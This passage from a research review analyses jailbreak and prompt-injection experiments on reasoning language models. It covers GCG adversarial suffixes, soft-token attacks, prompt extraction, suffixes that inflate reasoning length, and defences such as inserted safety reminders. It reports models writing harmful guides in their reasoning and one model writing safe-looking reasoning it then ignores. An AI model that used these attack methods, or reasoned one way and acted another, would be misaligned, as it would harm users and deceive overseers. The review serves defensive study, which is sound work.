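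Some of that protection may come from how TARS represents the prompt before it starts reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared the models' activations at that point for GCG prompts and for harmless questions that sound harmful. After they reduced the activations to two dimensions, TARS separated the two groups more widely than the other models did, including the one with the same training but no reasoning. They think that learning to reason also changed how the model represents requests. This is weak evidence, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances. Attacking TARS with its reasoning switched off would show more directly how much of its resistance is present before it reasons.

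### Safe answers after captured reasoning

Kim and colleagues show three outputs as examples of the failed GCG attacks described earlier. When asked how to disable the tracker on a rental scooter, TARS wrote a numbered guide in place of its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. In another output, it agreed to the request and called it illegal in the same sentence.

When asked for a death threat, TARS began reasoning in its usual style, refused within that reasoning and stopped without giving a final answer. In this case the suffix did not control how the response began, although it may have disrupted the format.

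The scooter example contradicts the simple idea that a model that starts badly continues badly. Kim and colleagues take it as evidence that TARS can answer safely even when its reasoning is disconnected from the answer. They also give this as a reason why reasoning helped the imitation model under GCG, since a model without reasoning writes only an answer, which is compromised if the attack controls how it begins.

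Their training suggests how this could happen. The reward depended only on the text after the end-of-reasoning marker, and it favoured refusals there for harmful requests. The marker may therefore act like the start of a new reply, where the model again tends to open with a refusal. If so, the concentration of refusal training in the first few words of a reply, which makes chat models fragile, partly helps a reasoning model, because an attacker has to overcome it twice. This is an inference from the training, and three examples can't show how common the pattern is. The 92.8% figure combines such cases with ordinary refusals that followed ordinary reasoning.

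The success rate also depends on whether the attacker can see the reasoning. TARS's 10% is the rate for an attacker who sees only the final answer. If a service displayed the reasoning, the person asking about the scooter would have received the guide, which was mostly generic advice about app settings.

### Would a better target change the ranking?

One objection to the TARS result is that a target resembling compliant reasoning would have made the attack stronger. Kim and colleagues reply that a better target should also strengthen the attack on the comparison models.

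Their reply works well for the imitation model, which reasons in the same format as TARS. GCG targeted the same point in both models' output, and a more natural target would suit both. The reply works less well for the model without reasoning, because the target already suited that model. More computation would strengthen the attack against it, but a target designed for reasoning would not. A better target is therefore likely to shrink the gap between TARS and that model under GCG.

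When Geisler and colleagues strengthened their attack by replacing the target string with a judge's scores, success rates rose on all five of their models and the ranking stayed the same, as one would expect if the reply is right. The gap between Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B, however, grew from 3 points to 17. None of the five is a reasoning model, so this is only a rough guide to what would happen with TARS. It suggests that a ranking can hold under a stronger attack even when absolute figures, such as a defence success rate of 90%, do not.

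Kim and colleagues may also have overestimated how impractical it is to target the final answer. They ruled it out partly because reasoning can exceed 1,000 tokens, but on another set of harmful requests they found that TARS wrote 290 to 457 tokens of reasoning on average, depending on the topic. With 400 tokens of fixed reasoning, the attack in the previous section's hypothetical example would need five times as much processing as one on a chat model, rather than eleven times. The harder problem is that the model writes new reasoning whenever the suffix changes.

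### gpt-oss-20b and two small models

Tan and colleagues ran GCG on a much larger model, gpt-oss-20b, and on two small chat models that don't reason. They used requests from AdvBench and a second set of requests, written by GPT-4o, for harmful scripts. They ran the attack ten times per request, each from a different random starting point. GPT-4o judged whether the responses were harmful, and for the small models they also reported phrase-matching results.

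| Model | Requests | Success, phrase matching | Success, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AdvBench | not reported | 4.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coding | not reported | 12.3% |

Phrase matching gives success rates 17 to 31 points higher than GPT-4o does. If nearly every response that GPT-4o called harmful also lacked a refusal phrase, then between a fifth and two fifths of the successes by phrase matching contained nothing harmful. A variant of GCG that Tan and colleagues designed shows how phrase matching can mislead someone trying to improve an attack. The variant sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised the phrase-matching rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, while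 the GPT-4o rate fell from 39.9% to 37.8%. Both changes are about the size of the variation between runs, but if the variant helped at all, it reduced refusal phrases without producing more harmful responses.

Tan and colleagues found lower success rates on larger models and conclude that larger models are harder to attack. They suggest that a larger model's loss has a more complicated shape, which makes good suffixes harder to find. But the three models came from three developers, so differences in safety training could also explain the trend. The TARS result also suggests that size isn't decisive, since GCG succeeded only about 10% of the time against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though under a different judge. Tan and colleagues also used a small search budget to keep the computation manageable. A fixed budget could well fall further short on a model of 20 billion parameters than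 on one of half a billion, so the 4% success rate is probably an underestimate.

They also conclude from the coding requests, which succeeded more often than AdvBench requests on all three models, that an attacker can exploit reasoning itself. They argue that a model checking its own response for harm will find harmful code harder to recognize than harmful prose. This explanation is plausible for gpt-oss-20b. But the biggest difference, from 39.9% to 63.4%, appeared on Llama-3.2-1B, which has no reasoning stage to exploit. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the difference was within the variation between runs. A simpler explanation is that these models have had less training in refusing requests for code, or that the requests written by GPT-4o were easier to comply with. The second possibility seems not to apply to gpt-oss-20b, where Tan and colleagues report that requests almost never succeeded without a suffix.

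### Was gpt-oss-20b reasoning?

The 4% is useful evidence about deliberation only if gpt-oss-20b deliberated, and it isn't clear that it did. Tan and colleagues mention its "thinking responses" when they explain why they dropped phrase matching. But the two successful outputs they print, one with stray fragments of text in the middle, go straight into the answer without any reasoning. Tan and colleagues also don't state the model's reasoning setting or where in its output they placed the target string.

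One possible explanation is that the paper printed only the final answers, in which case the model reasoned first and the suffixes occasionally got a harmful answer anyway. Another is that the suffixes made the model skip its reasoning and begin answering at once, which a target string at the very start of the output would encourage. In that case, gpt-oss-20b was behaving like a chat model when the attack succeeded, and the suffixes worked by preventing the reasoning, not by overcoming it.

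The low rate could mean that reasoning blocked most of the attacks, or that the model seldom left its usual format. The result shows that GCG can run on a reasoning model of this size and produce some harmful output, but it doesn't measure how much the reasoning helped.

### Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1

Two teams developing defences ran GCG on distilled versions of R1, so their tests are the closest to a widely used reasoning model. In *ReasoningGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the distilled Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. GPT-4o scored the reasoning text and the final answer separately from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

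| Model | Prompt | Harmful reasoning text | Harmful final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | Plain AdvBench request | 40% | 32% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | GCG | 58% | 46% |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | PAIR | 46% | 46% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | Plain AdvBench request | 26% | 22% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | GCG | 24% | 22% |
| Distilled Llama-8B | PAIR | 30% | 42% |

GCG raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points on the distilled Qwen but did not raise it on the distilled Llama. The percentages are all even, which suggests that each test used 50 requests. If so, the 14-point increase is only seven requests and could easily be due to chance. Without a suffix, these models already give harmful answers to between a fifth and a third of requests, so most of the 46% rate for GCG on Qwen may not be due to the suffix.

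Another result supports this. Paraphrasing a prompt normally destroys a gibberish string. When Wang and colleagues had the prompt paraphrased before it reached the distilled Qwen, GCG's success rate fell to 30%, almost exactly the rate for the plain request.

Under GCG, the distilled Qwen's reasoning was harmful in 58% of cases and its answers in 46%. The judge therefore gave the worst score to the reasoning but not to the answer in at least 12% of cases, as it might have with TARS and the scooter. The opposite happened with SAFEPATH, the safety phrase that Jeung and colleagues trained into the distilled Llama. Wang and colleagues tested this defence under GCG and found harmful reasoning in 0% of cases and harmful answers in 34%. Without an attack, the rates were 0% and 40%. Wang and colleagues had a competing defence and used a small sample, and SAFEPATH's developers reported much better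 results. But if Wang and colleagues' figures are right, the model had learned to write reasoning that looked safe and then ignore it.

More thorough safety training worked better. RealSafe-R1, also tested in the same study, is an R1 distillation retrained on examples of cautious reasoning. No GCG attack succeeded on either its Qwen or its Llama version. Like the models that failed, these versions reason before they answer, so the difference must come from what they learned to do while reasoning. The result is much stronger evidence of robustness if the researchers optimized new suffixes on the retrained models than if they reused suffixes from the originals.

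### The same attack under two judges

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) attacked the same distilled Qwen-7B in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, using harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They judged the responses with Llama Guard 3 and also counted refusal phrases. The table gives the results as successes for the attacker. DeepInception is a handwritten jailbreak that puts the request inside a story.

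| Attack | Unsafe according to Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 48% |
| GCG | 43% | 67% |
| PAIR | 32% | 87% |
| DeepInception | 38% | 92% |
| AutoDAN | 56% | 56% |

GCG raised the success rate by 19 points when measured by phrase matching but lowered it by 4 points when measured by Llama Guard. The attacks rank in nearly opposite orders under the two measures, with DeepInception the best by phrase matching and AutoDAN the best by Llama Guard. Only AutoDAN made the model's answers more harmful than its answers to the plain requests.

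A suffix that removes refusals without making answers more harmful is probably derailing the model, as Yamaguchi and colleagues sometimes saw. Kim, Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran GCG with three defences in place. With each defence, refusal phrases fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of unsafe answers changed by at most 4 points.

Llama Guard is also an imperfect judge. On the plain requests, version 3 labeled 47% of the answers unsafe and version 4 labeled 27% of the same answers unsafe. That 20-point gap is larger than any effect of GCG measured with a content judge on the R1 distillations.

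Kim, Jin and colleagues classified segments of the distilled model's reasoning and found that self-questioning about whether a request breaks the rules was common before safe answers and almost absent before unsafe ones. Their defence inserts a question of this kind when the model's confidence in its next word is very high, which they treat as a sign that it has settled on a course. One such insertion raised the share of safe answers under GCG from 57% to 90%, but it also raised refusals of harmless questions from 4.4% to 19.2%. Wang and colleagues inserted a similar reminder at a point chosen using the model's attention, and GCG's success rate fell to 0% on both of their models.

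So an R1 distillation can often reach a safe answer with a suffix in the prompt, if something makes it stop and consider the request. Without that, it frequently fails to reach one, even when there is no suffix. These models are poor subjects for testing whether optimized suffixes become effective again against models that deliberate, because their weak refusal training leaves little refusal for a suffix to overcome. Both teams also tested their defences on QwQ-32B, but on requests without GCG suffixes.

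### A result on a safeguard model

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of up to 80% on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's open-weight safeguard model, compared with under 50% for earlier methods. The March version of the paper reported up to 40%, compared with at most 10% for earlier methods.

### Direct optimization and transfer

In published results, suffixes transferred from another model often work better than suffixes optimized directly on the target. Direct optimization should do at least as well, because the attacker could start from the transferred suffix and improve it. Transferred prompts from IRIS, the refusal-suppressing attack, worked on 48% to 66% of requests to OpenAI's reasoning models, whereas direct GCG worked 4% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. At least part of this gap exists because IRIS is a stronger attack than GCG. Tan and colleagues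 also ran GCG on a small budget, and the target models and judges differed.

Similar numbers are no more informative. GCG's 46% on the distilled Qwen-7B is almost the same as the 47.4% that ready-made suffixes achieved on the full DeepSeek-R1 in the garak test. But the distilled model has about one hundredth as many parameters as R1, the judges differed, and only one of the two studies measured the model's behavior without a suffix.

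Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection experiment allows a fairer comparison, because it used the same tasks for both models and a program checked every result in the same way. Strings optimized on Qwen3-4B for a single task worked 61.3% of the time on that model and 21.7% of the time on Qwen3-235B-Thinking. For universal strings, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 22.3%. Direct optimization had a clear advantage, but the comparison exaggerates it because the second model is nearly sixty times larger and the researchers kept only tasks on which the strings had already worked on Qwen3-4B, which raises the first figure in each pair. Qwen3-4B can also run with its reasoning turned off, so the 61.3% is evidence about reasoning models only if reasoning was on.

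A proper measurement of the advantage would test suffixes optimized against a reasoning model and suffixes optimized against other models on that same model, which should reliably refuse plain requests. Both kinds would get the same number of tries, and one judge would grade the final answers. gpt-oss-20b would be a reasonable choice, since its weights are public and it almost never complied without a suffix in the tests by Tan and colleagues.

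## Does more thinking time lower the success of an optimized suffix?

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that many attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and that some stopped succeeding. This is the main evidence for the idea that longer thinking stops adversarial suffixes from working, but the attacks tested at different thinking times were mostly readable text. The one closest to GCG fed optimized numbers directly into the model. Later work on open models also found that longer reasoning made some attacks less successful, but that it made attacks more successful when the attacker could read the reasoning.

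### What OpenAI varied

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how often attacks succeeded while varying the attacker's resources, such as prompt length or number of tries, and how much the model reasoned. They controlled the amount of reasoning by requesting more or less reasoning effort. They didn't train the models on these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

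Many of the tasks are deliberately artificial. In the arithmetic tasks, the attacker writes text between two markers, and the prompt tells the model to ignore that text and solve the sum or competition problem that follows. The attacker wins if the model answers 42, the correct answer plus 1, or 7 times the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues preferred such tasks because anyone can check whether the attack worked, whereas people often disagree about whether a reply to a harmful request breaks a policy. In another task, the model answers a factual question using a web page where the attacker has planted instructions to output a particular word.

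One of the attacks, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the attacker's part of the prompt with examples that end in the answer the attacker wants. Longer prompts worked better on the arithmetic tasks, but for any fixed prompt length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. On the web page task, more reasoning cut the attacker's success to zero in most settings.

Success sometimes rises with more reasoning before it falls. When the attacker wanted the model to output 7 times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then failed again. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first reasoned too little to carry out the attacker's instruction, which required solving the problem and then multiplying the answer by 7.

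They also had 40 testers try to get o1-preview to break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 working prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
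| Share of the 80 prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. This is a real gain in robustness on realistic requests, but the success rate was still far from zero, and the share of prompts that carried over barely changed across the top three levels.

### Where more thinking didn't help

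More reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could rephrase harmful requests. The attacker was a language model that proposed a prompt, read a description of o1's response, and tried again up to 25 times. It consistently succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Extra reasoning also didn't clearly help against many-shot prompts when the requests were put in the past tense, asking how people used to do something. These attacks succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original requests.

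Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to ambiguity. The attacker usually starts by removing any sign of bad intent, and the resulting question may be one that OpenAI's policies allow the model to answer. In one of their examples, the model describes how people have plagiarized academic work in the past, and the judge counts this as assistance with plagiarism although nothing in the reply is illegal. This explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show whether reasoning protects against requests that really are harmful.

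A GCG suffix leaves the request unchanged. A request for a phishing message is just as clearly harmful with gibberish appended, so ambiguity is a much weaker excuse for complying. A test with suffixes would therefore have avoided some of the trouble Zaremba and colleagues had with rephrased requests.

Zaremba and colleagues found other exceptions too. A prompt designed to make the model think less made many-shot attacks more successful, especially on o1-mini. Reasoning also helps only on average. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than on typical runs. They suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, though it might also reason longest on prompts it was already handling badly.

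### Do the ready-made jailbreaks include GCG suffixes?

Zaremba and colleagues list no GCG-style suffix in their summary of attacks. Their white-box text attack uses vectors instead of tokens, and their gradient-based image attack uses images that other researchers had optimized against a different model. But they also tested o1 on 35 ready-made jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, which may include transferred suffixes.

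Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks when they introduced StrongREJECT, including two versions of GCG. According to the benchmark's software documentation, *strong_reject.jailbreaks*, one version comes from HarmBench and the other from Zou and colleagues. The example for the HarmBench version appends a ready-made string to the request, so it is a transferred suffix. Zaremba and colleagues say their 35 jailbreaks came from social media and research papers, but they don't list them. If they started with the same 37 and removed two, their set includes at least one GCG version unless those two were the GCG versions.

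Even if both are included, the result is weak evidence about suffixes. For each of 60 harmful requests, Zaremba and colleagues applied all the jailbreaks and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of the responses, which is three or four responses per request if each jailbreak produced one. This score improved almost steadily as the model reasoned for longer. But Souly and colleagues found that the GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo and not on GPT-4o or Llama-3.1 70B. If the suffixes were equally weak against o1, the responses to them would seldom be among the worst 10%, and the improvement would come from how o1 handled the stronger, readable jailbreaks.

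### The soft-token test

The attack closest to GCG in these experiments uses soft tokens. A language model first converts every token into a list of numbers called an embedding vector. GCG uses gradients to choose among real tokens, whereas a soft-token attack adjusts the vectors directly, so they need not match any real token. Zaremba and colleagues put soft tokens between the markers in the arithmetic tasks. They sampled reasoning texts for a set of training problems at several levels of reasoning, then optimized the vectors to make each reasoning text, followed by the attacker's answer, as likely as possible. On new problems, where the model wrote new reasoning, more thinking lowered the attack's success in nearly all tasks. The model was most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. Several unrestricted soft tokens brought the success rate close to 100%,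 and the optimized vectors could be more than 1,000 times as large as ordinary embeddings. When the researchers limited the vectors to ordinary size, more thinking still helped, but the attack remained quite effective with enough soft tokens at the levels they tested.

Writing v for the soft tokens, z for a sampled reasoning text and t for the attacker's answer, the loss is

L(v) = −Σ [log p(z | x, v) + log p(t | x, v, z)]

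where the sum runs over the sampled reasoning texts. This objective rewards both halves of a successful attack on a reasoning model: the model has to write the reasoning, and the target has to follow it. Making a model reproduce more than 1,000 tokens exactly is very hard for a suffix. The reasoning texts here were the model's own, however, so the vectors only had to leave its usual reasoning undisturbed and change the ending.

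In one successful run, for example, the model solved a competition problem correctly, reaching 259, and noted that it should ignore the text between the markers. It then gave 42 as its answer. Because the model didn't use its sound reasoning, more reasoning would not obviously have helped.

Every real token is one of the vectors an attacker could choose as a soft token, so an attack with real tokens can't be stronger than the best attack with the same number of unrestricted soft tokens. Zaremba and colleagues therefore suggest that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success. But a bound near 100% rules out almost nothing, and it doesn't show how quickly a real suffix would become less effective as the model reasons longer. The bound also applies only to suffixes with the same number of tokens, and a GCG suffix usually has many more than the one or two vectors used in some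 of these tests.

The task also differs from a jailbreak. The arithmetic prompt includes an instruction to ignore specific text, which the model has to notice and follow. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole prompt and includes no instruction to ignore the suffix, so the model has to rely on the safety rules it learned in training.

### Open models and longer budgets

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the idea on 12 open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 series, QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They criticize the OpenAI paper for giving little detail on how it increased the reasoning, and they use a simple method called budget forcing. They cut off the model's reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and make it answer. If the model tries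 to finish earlier, they add a word that prompts it to keep thinking. They tried budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

The experiments covered three kinds of attack. For prompt injection, the model had to carry out a task on a document and ignore an unrelated question planted in it. For prompt extraction, it had to keep a passcode secret from a user who tried to trick it into revealing the code. The harmful-request test used 450 questions from the SORRY-Bench benchmark without any jailbreak, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused. The table gives the approximate share of attempts that the model resisted.

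| Attack | Text graded | Model | Budget of 100 tokens | Budget of 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Final answer | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Prompt extraction | Final answer | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Final answer | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection | Reasoning text | Distilled Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

The first two rows agree with what Zaremba and colleagues found on o1. But Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to their prompts, which told the model to follow instructions only from the task and not from the document. Extra reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply that rule. The prompts for harmful requests included no such rule, and the refusal rate for those requests stayed about the same however long the models thought.

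Of the three, the harmful requests are closest to a jailbreak, so they are the most relevant to suffixes. Wu and colleagues, like Zaremba and colleagues, suggest that the ambiguity of harmful requests limits the benefit of thinking time. Another explanation that fits both studies is that thinking time helps most when the prompt contains a clear rule for the model to find.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

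The trend reverses in the last row of the table, where Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning text instead of the final answer. Longer budgets made the models less safe. The distilled Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60%, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%, depending on the model.

Their explanation is that each extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing the secret or the harmful content, then over L tokens

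P(at least one leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but a leak can't be undone once the attacker has read it. Reasoning that recovers after a leak therefore helps the final answer without improving this measure, so some of the decline follows directly from the choice of measure.

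How much the fall from 90% to under 20% matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who plants an instruction in a document usually cares only about the final output, so in that case the fall matters less than it seems. If the model wrote down the answer to the planted question while deciding to ignore it, this measure would probably count that as a failure. But a leaked passcode does harm wherever it appears, and so do detailed harmful instructions. Harmful instructions are the relevant case for suffixes, because a model like TARS can write a harmful guide in its reasoning and then refuse.

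Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk but not all. Some systems can use tools while they think, so an attacker may succeed through a tool call before the model answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools inside their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning resisted planted instructions 100% of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. They also cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. The success rate was low, but the participants were attacking by hand.

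None of these experiments used optimized text. Wu and colleagues say they used straightforward attacks and leave attacks designed for the reasoning text to future work.

### The RICH hypothesis

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using photographs that other researchers had subtly altered to fool an earlier model. These images are the closest equivalent to a transferred suffix in their experiments. They fooled o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why more reasoning helped so much less against these images.

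The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) is that extra computation improves robustness more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. The reasoning is that a model has to understand an input well enough to apply a rule to it. A model that mistakes a picture of a duck for a person swimming will still get the answer wrong, however long it reasons. Training on attacked inputs should fix this, so the hypothesis predicts that models that already resist an attack gain more from thinking than models that don't.

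McDonald and colleagues ran gradient-based tests, but on images. They compared three related models that accept images: LLaVA-v1.5, which had no training on attacked images, FARE-LLaVA, which had a little, and Delta2-LLaVA, which had a lot. The attacker followed the gradient to alter an image in small steps until the model wrongly described a feature of the object in it, for example by calling a ball a cube. These models don't reason at length, so the researchers increased the computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed over 12 combinations of image and question, with a small and a large limit on changes to the image.

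| Model | Small changes, no instruction | Small changes, five repeats | Large changes, no instruction | Large changes, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | not broken in 100 steps | not broken in 100 steps | 25.4 | 63.2 |

Delta2-LLaVA gained by far the most under large changes, as the hypothesis predicts. FARE-LLaVA gained more under small changes, which stay closer to its training data, although that increase is about as large as the uncertainty in each average. Repeating an instruction also differs from reasoning for longer, because the instruction is in the prompt before the model writes anything. This experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can recover while it thinks.

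A second set of tests comes closer to that. McDonald and colleagues asked the same three models to classify 200 altered photographs, first immediately and then after describing the image. Describing the image first raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62% to 73% for Delta2-LLaVA. Only the last two gains met their strict threshold for significance, but the three gains differ by only a few points, which isn't much on 200 images. They also tested InternVL 3.5, a model built on gpt-oss-20b that accepts images and reasons at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning substantially improved its accuracy on altered images only after they had retrained the part that processes images to resist such changes.

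### What RICH predicts for gibberish

A GCG suffix is very unlike ordinary writing, so perplexity filters catch it easily. On the simplest reading of RICH, longer thinking should help little against a suffix unless the developer has trained the model on similar strings. It should help more against fluent jailbreaks, which resemble text the model has seen many times.

But the hypothesis is about the components of an input, and the tokens in a suffix each appear in the training data, even though their combination is strange. If closeness to the training data depends on the individual tokens, a model may understand a suffix well enough for reasoning to help. McDonald and colleagues measure closeness for images, by how much an attacker may change an image and how much the model trained on such changes. They don't offer an equivalent for text, so the prediction depends on whether one judges a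 suffix by its tokens or by their combination.

The soft-token results only partly fit the simple reading. With one size-limited soft token, Zaremba and colleagues found a vector relatively far from the embedding of any real token, which makes it stranger than any suffix, yet longer thinking still helped against soft tokens in most tasks. Several unrestricted vectors overwhelmed the model, as RICH would predict for a much larger departure from the training data.

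RICH also predicts that training on suffixes should make longer thinking more useful, beyond any protection the training itself gives. Souly and colleagues suspect that developers may already have trained newer models against GCG suffixes. TARS's safety training included gibberish prompts, but Kim and colleagues compared training methods and did not vary how long each model thought.

### Which parts have researchers tested on suffixes?

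Several experiments on token suffixes, such as the garak tests by Krishna and colleagues, compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. These comparisons don't show how longer thinking affects a single model, because the models in each pair also differ in training.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection against AI agents, includes GCG suffixes optimized on Llama-3-8B and compares different models' attack success rates with the number of reasoning tokens they used. It describes these results as associations and says that the data don't show the effect of making an agent reason less. For example, a model that reasons more may also have had more safety training.

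Researchers weakened GCG by inserting safety reminders into the reasoning of distilled R1 models. This comes closer to a causal result because the effect was measured on the same model with and without the reminders. But the reminders changed what the model thought about rather than how long it thought, so more of the same reasoning might not have weakened the attack.

| Claim | Tested with token suffixes? | What the evidence comes from |
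|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models resist suffixes better than ordinary models | Yes, with mixed results | Pairs of related models, and TARS |
| A safety reminder in the reasoning weakens a suffix | Yes | Distilled R1 models |
| Longer thinking by the same model weakens the attack | No | Many-shot prompts, planted instructions, human testers and soft tokens |
| Success falls to zero with enough thinking | No | Mostly arithmetic and web page tasks with a clear rule |

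The last two claims make up the idea that longer thinking neutralizes suffixes, and both are inferred from other attacks. The inference is reasonable for a suffix that acts like a planted instruction, since thinking helped against planted instructions on both o1 and open models. It is weaker for a suffix meant to get harmful output, because longer thinking did not help against plain harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' tests.

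A test on suffixes would also need the plain request as a control at every thinking budget. Suppose a suffix succeeds 40% of the time with a budget of 500 tokens and 20% with 8,000, while the plain request succeeds 30% and 10% of the time. The attack's success rate has halved, but the suffix still adds 10 points at both budgets, so it is as effective as before and the drop comes from the model refusing more often.

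## Can an optimized suffix change how long a model thinks?

An attacker can influence how long a model reasons, which the researchers set themselves in the experiments on thinking time. In 2025, researchers used GCG to find ten-token suffixes that made two small reasoning models write three to nine times as much reasoning about simple maths problems. The models' answers were about as accurate as before, or more accurate. This is good evidence that meaningless text can steer a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that such text can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

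### How the suffixes work

In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues attacked the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B versions of DeepSeek-R1. An attacker would want long outputs because they use up a provider's computing time, slow the service for other users, and raise the bill of anyone who pays by the token.

GCG needs a target, which here was a long solution to the same problem. The researchers got it by giving the model a prompt they had tuned to produce long replies. The attack succeeds with any long reasoning, so the target only has to guide the search, and the model doesn't have to reproduce it word for word.

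The first of the loss's three terms makes the target text more likely, but counts only the few tokens whose probability depends heavily on the prompt. Most words in a long text can be predicted from the words just before them, whatever the prompt, so a suffix has little influence on them. When Si and colleagues counted every token equally, the distilled Llama's reasoning averaged 660 tokens, not much more than the 574 it wrote without a suffix. Counting only the prompt-dependent tokens raised the average to 1,100.

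The second term encourages words that tend to open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The third discourages the markers that end the reasoning and the output. Adding only the second term to the first made little difference (1,169 tokens), while adding only the third had a larger effect (1,447 tokens). Using all three gave 1,914 tokens.

### Results on maths problems

Si and colleagues took 50 school-level word problems each from GSM8K and ORCA. As a control, they appended ten random tokens. The table gives average reasoning length in tokens and the share of correct answers under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token.

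| Model and problems | Reasoning, no suffix | Reasoning, random suffix | Reasoning, optimized suffix | Accuracy, no suffix | Accuracy, optimized suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama, GSM8K | 574 | 496 | 1,914 | 70% | 92% |
| Distilled Qwen, GSM8K | 169 | 167 | 1,531 | 82% | 88% |
| Distilled Llama, ORCA | 344 | 338 | 1,575 | 82% | 80% |
| Distilled Qwen, ORCA | 379 | 532 | 1,459 | 86% | 88% |

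The increase is far too large for the extra text alone to explain, since random tokens had little effect in three of the four rows. Reasoning length also increased when the models picked their output tokens partly at random, rising on GSM8K from 476 to 1,437 tokens for the distilled Llama and from 176 to 1,479 for the distilled Qwen.

The accuracy figures are less reliable. With 50 problems, each problem counts for two percentage points, so three of the four changes amount to three problems or fewer. Only the distilled Llama's gain on GSM8K, from 35 correct answers to 46, is clearly more than noise. Si and colleagues suggest that the longer reasoning improved the model's problem-solving. Another possible explanation is that the suffix carried a hint, because they optimized a separate suffix for each problem, aimed it at a worked solution to that problem, and tested it on the same problem.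 The prompt-dependent tokens in a solution probably include some of its numbers.

Each suffix was made for one problem, so the experiment also doesn't show that a single suffix could lengthen reasoning on whatever problem a user asks.

### Larger models

Si and colleagues then tried their GSM8K suffixes unchanged on four larger models, two of them from OpenAI. The table shows the average change in reasoning tokens.

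| Target model | Reasoning, no suffix | Change, suffixes from Llama | Change, suffixes from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 205 | +224 | +386 |
| o3-mini | 247 | +199 | +398 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,071 | −74 | +224 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,912 | −151 | +577 |

Accuracy changed by no more than four points in either direction. The suffixes from Llama slightly shortened the reasoning of R1 and QwQ. Si and colleagues suspect this is because R1 and QwQ share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) with Qwen but not with Llama. But both sets of suffixes worked on o1-mini and o3-mini, so a shared tokenizer can't be necessary.

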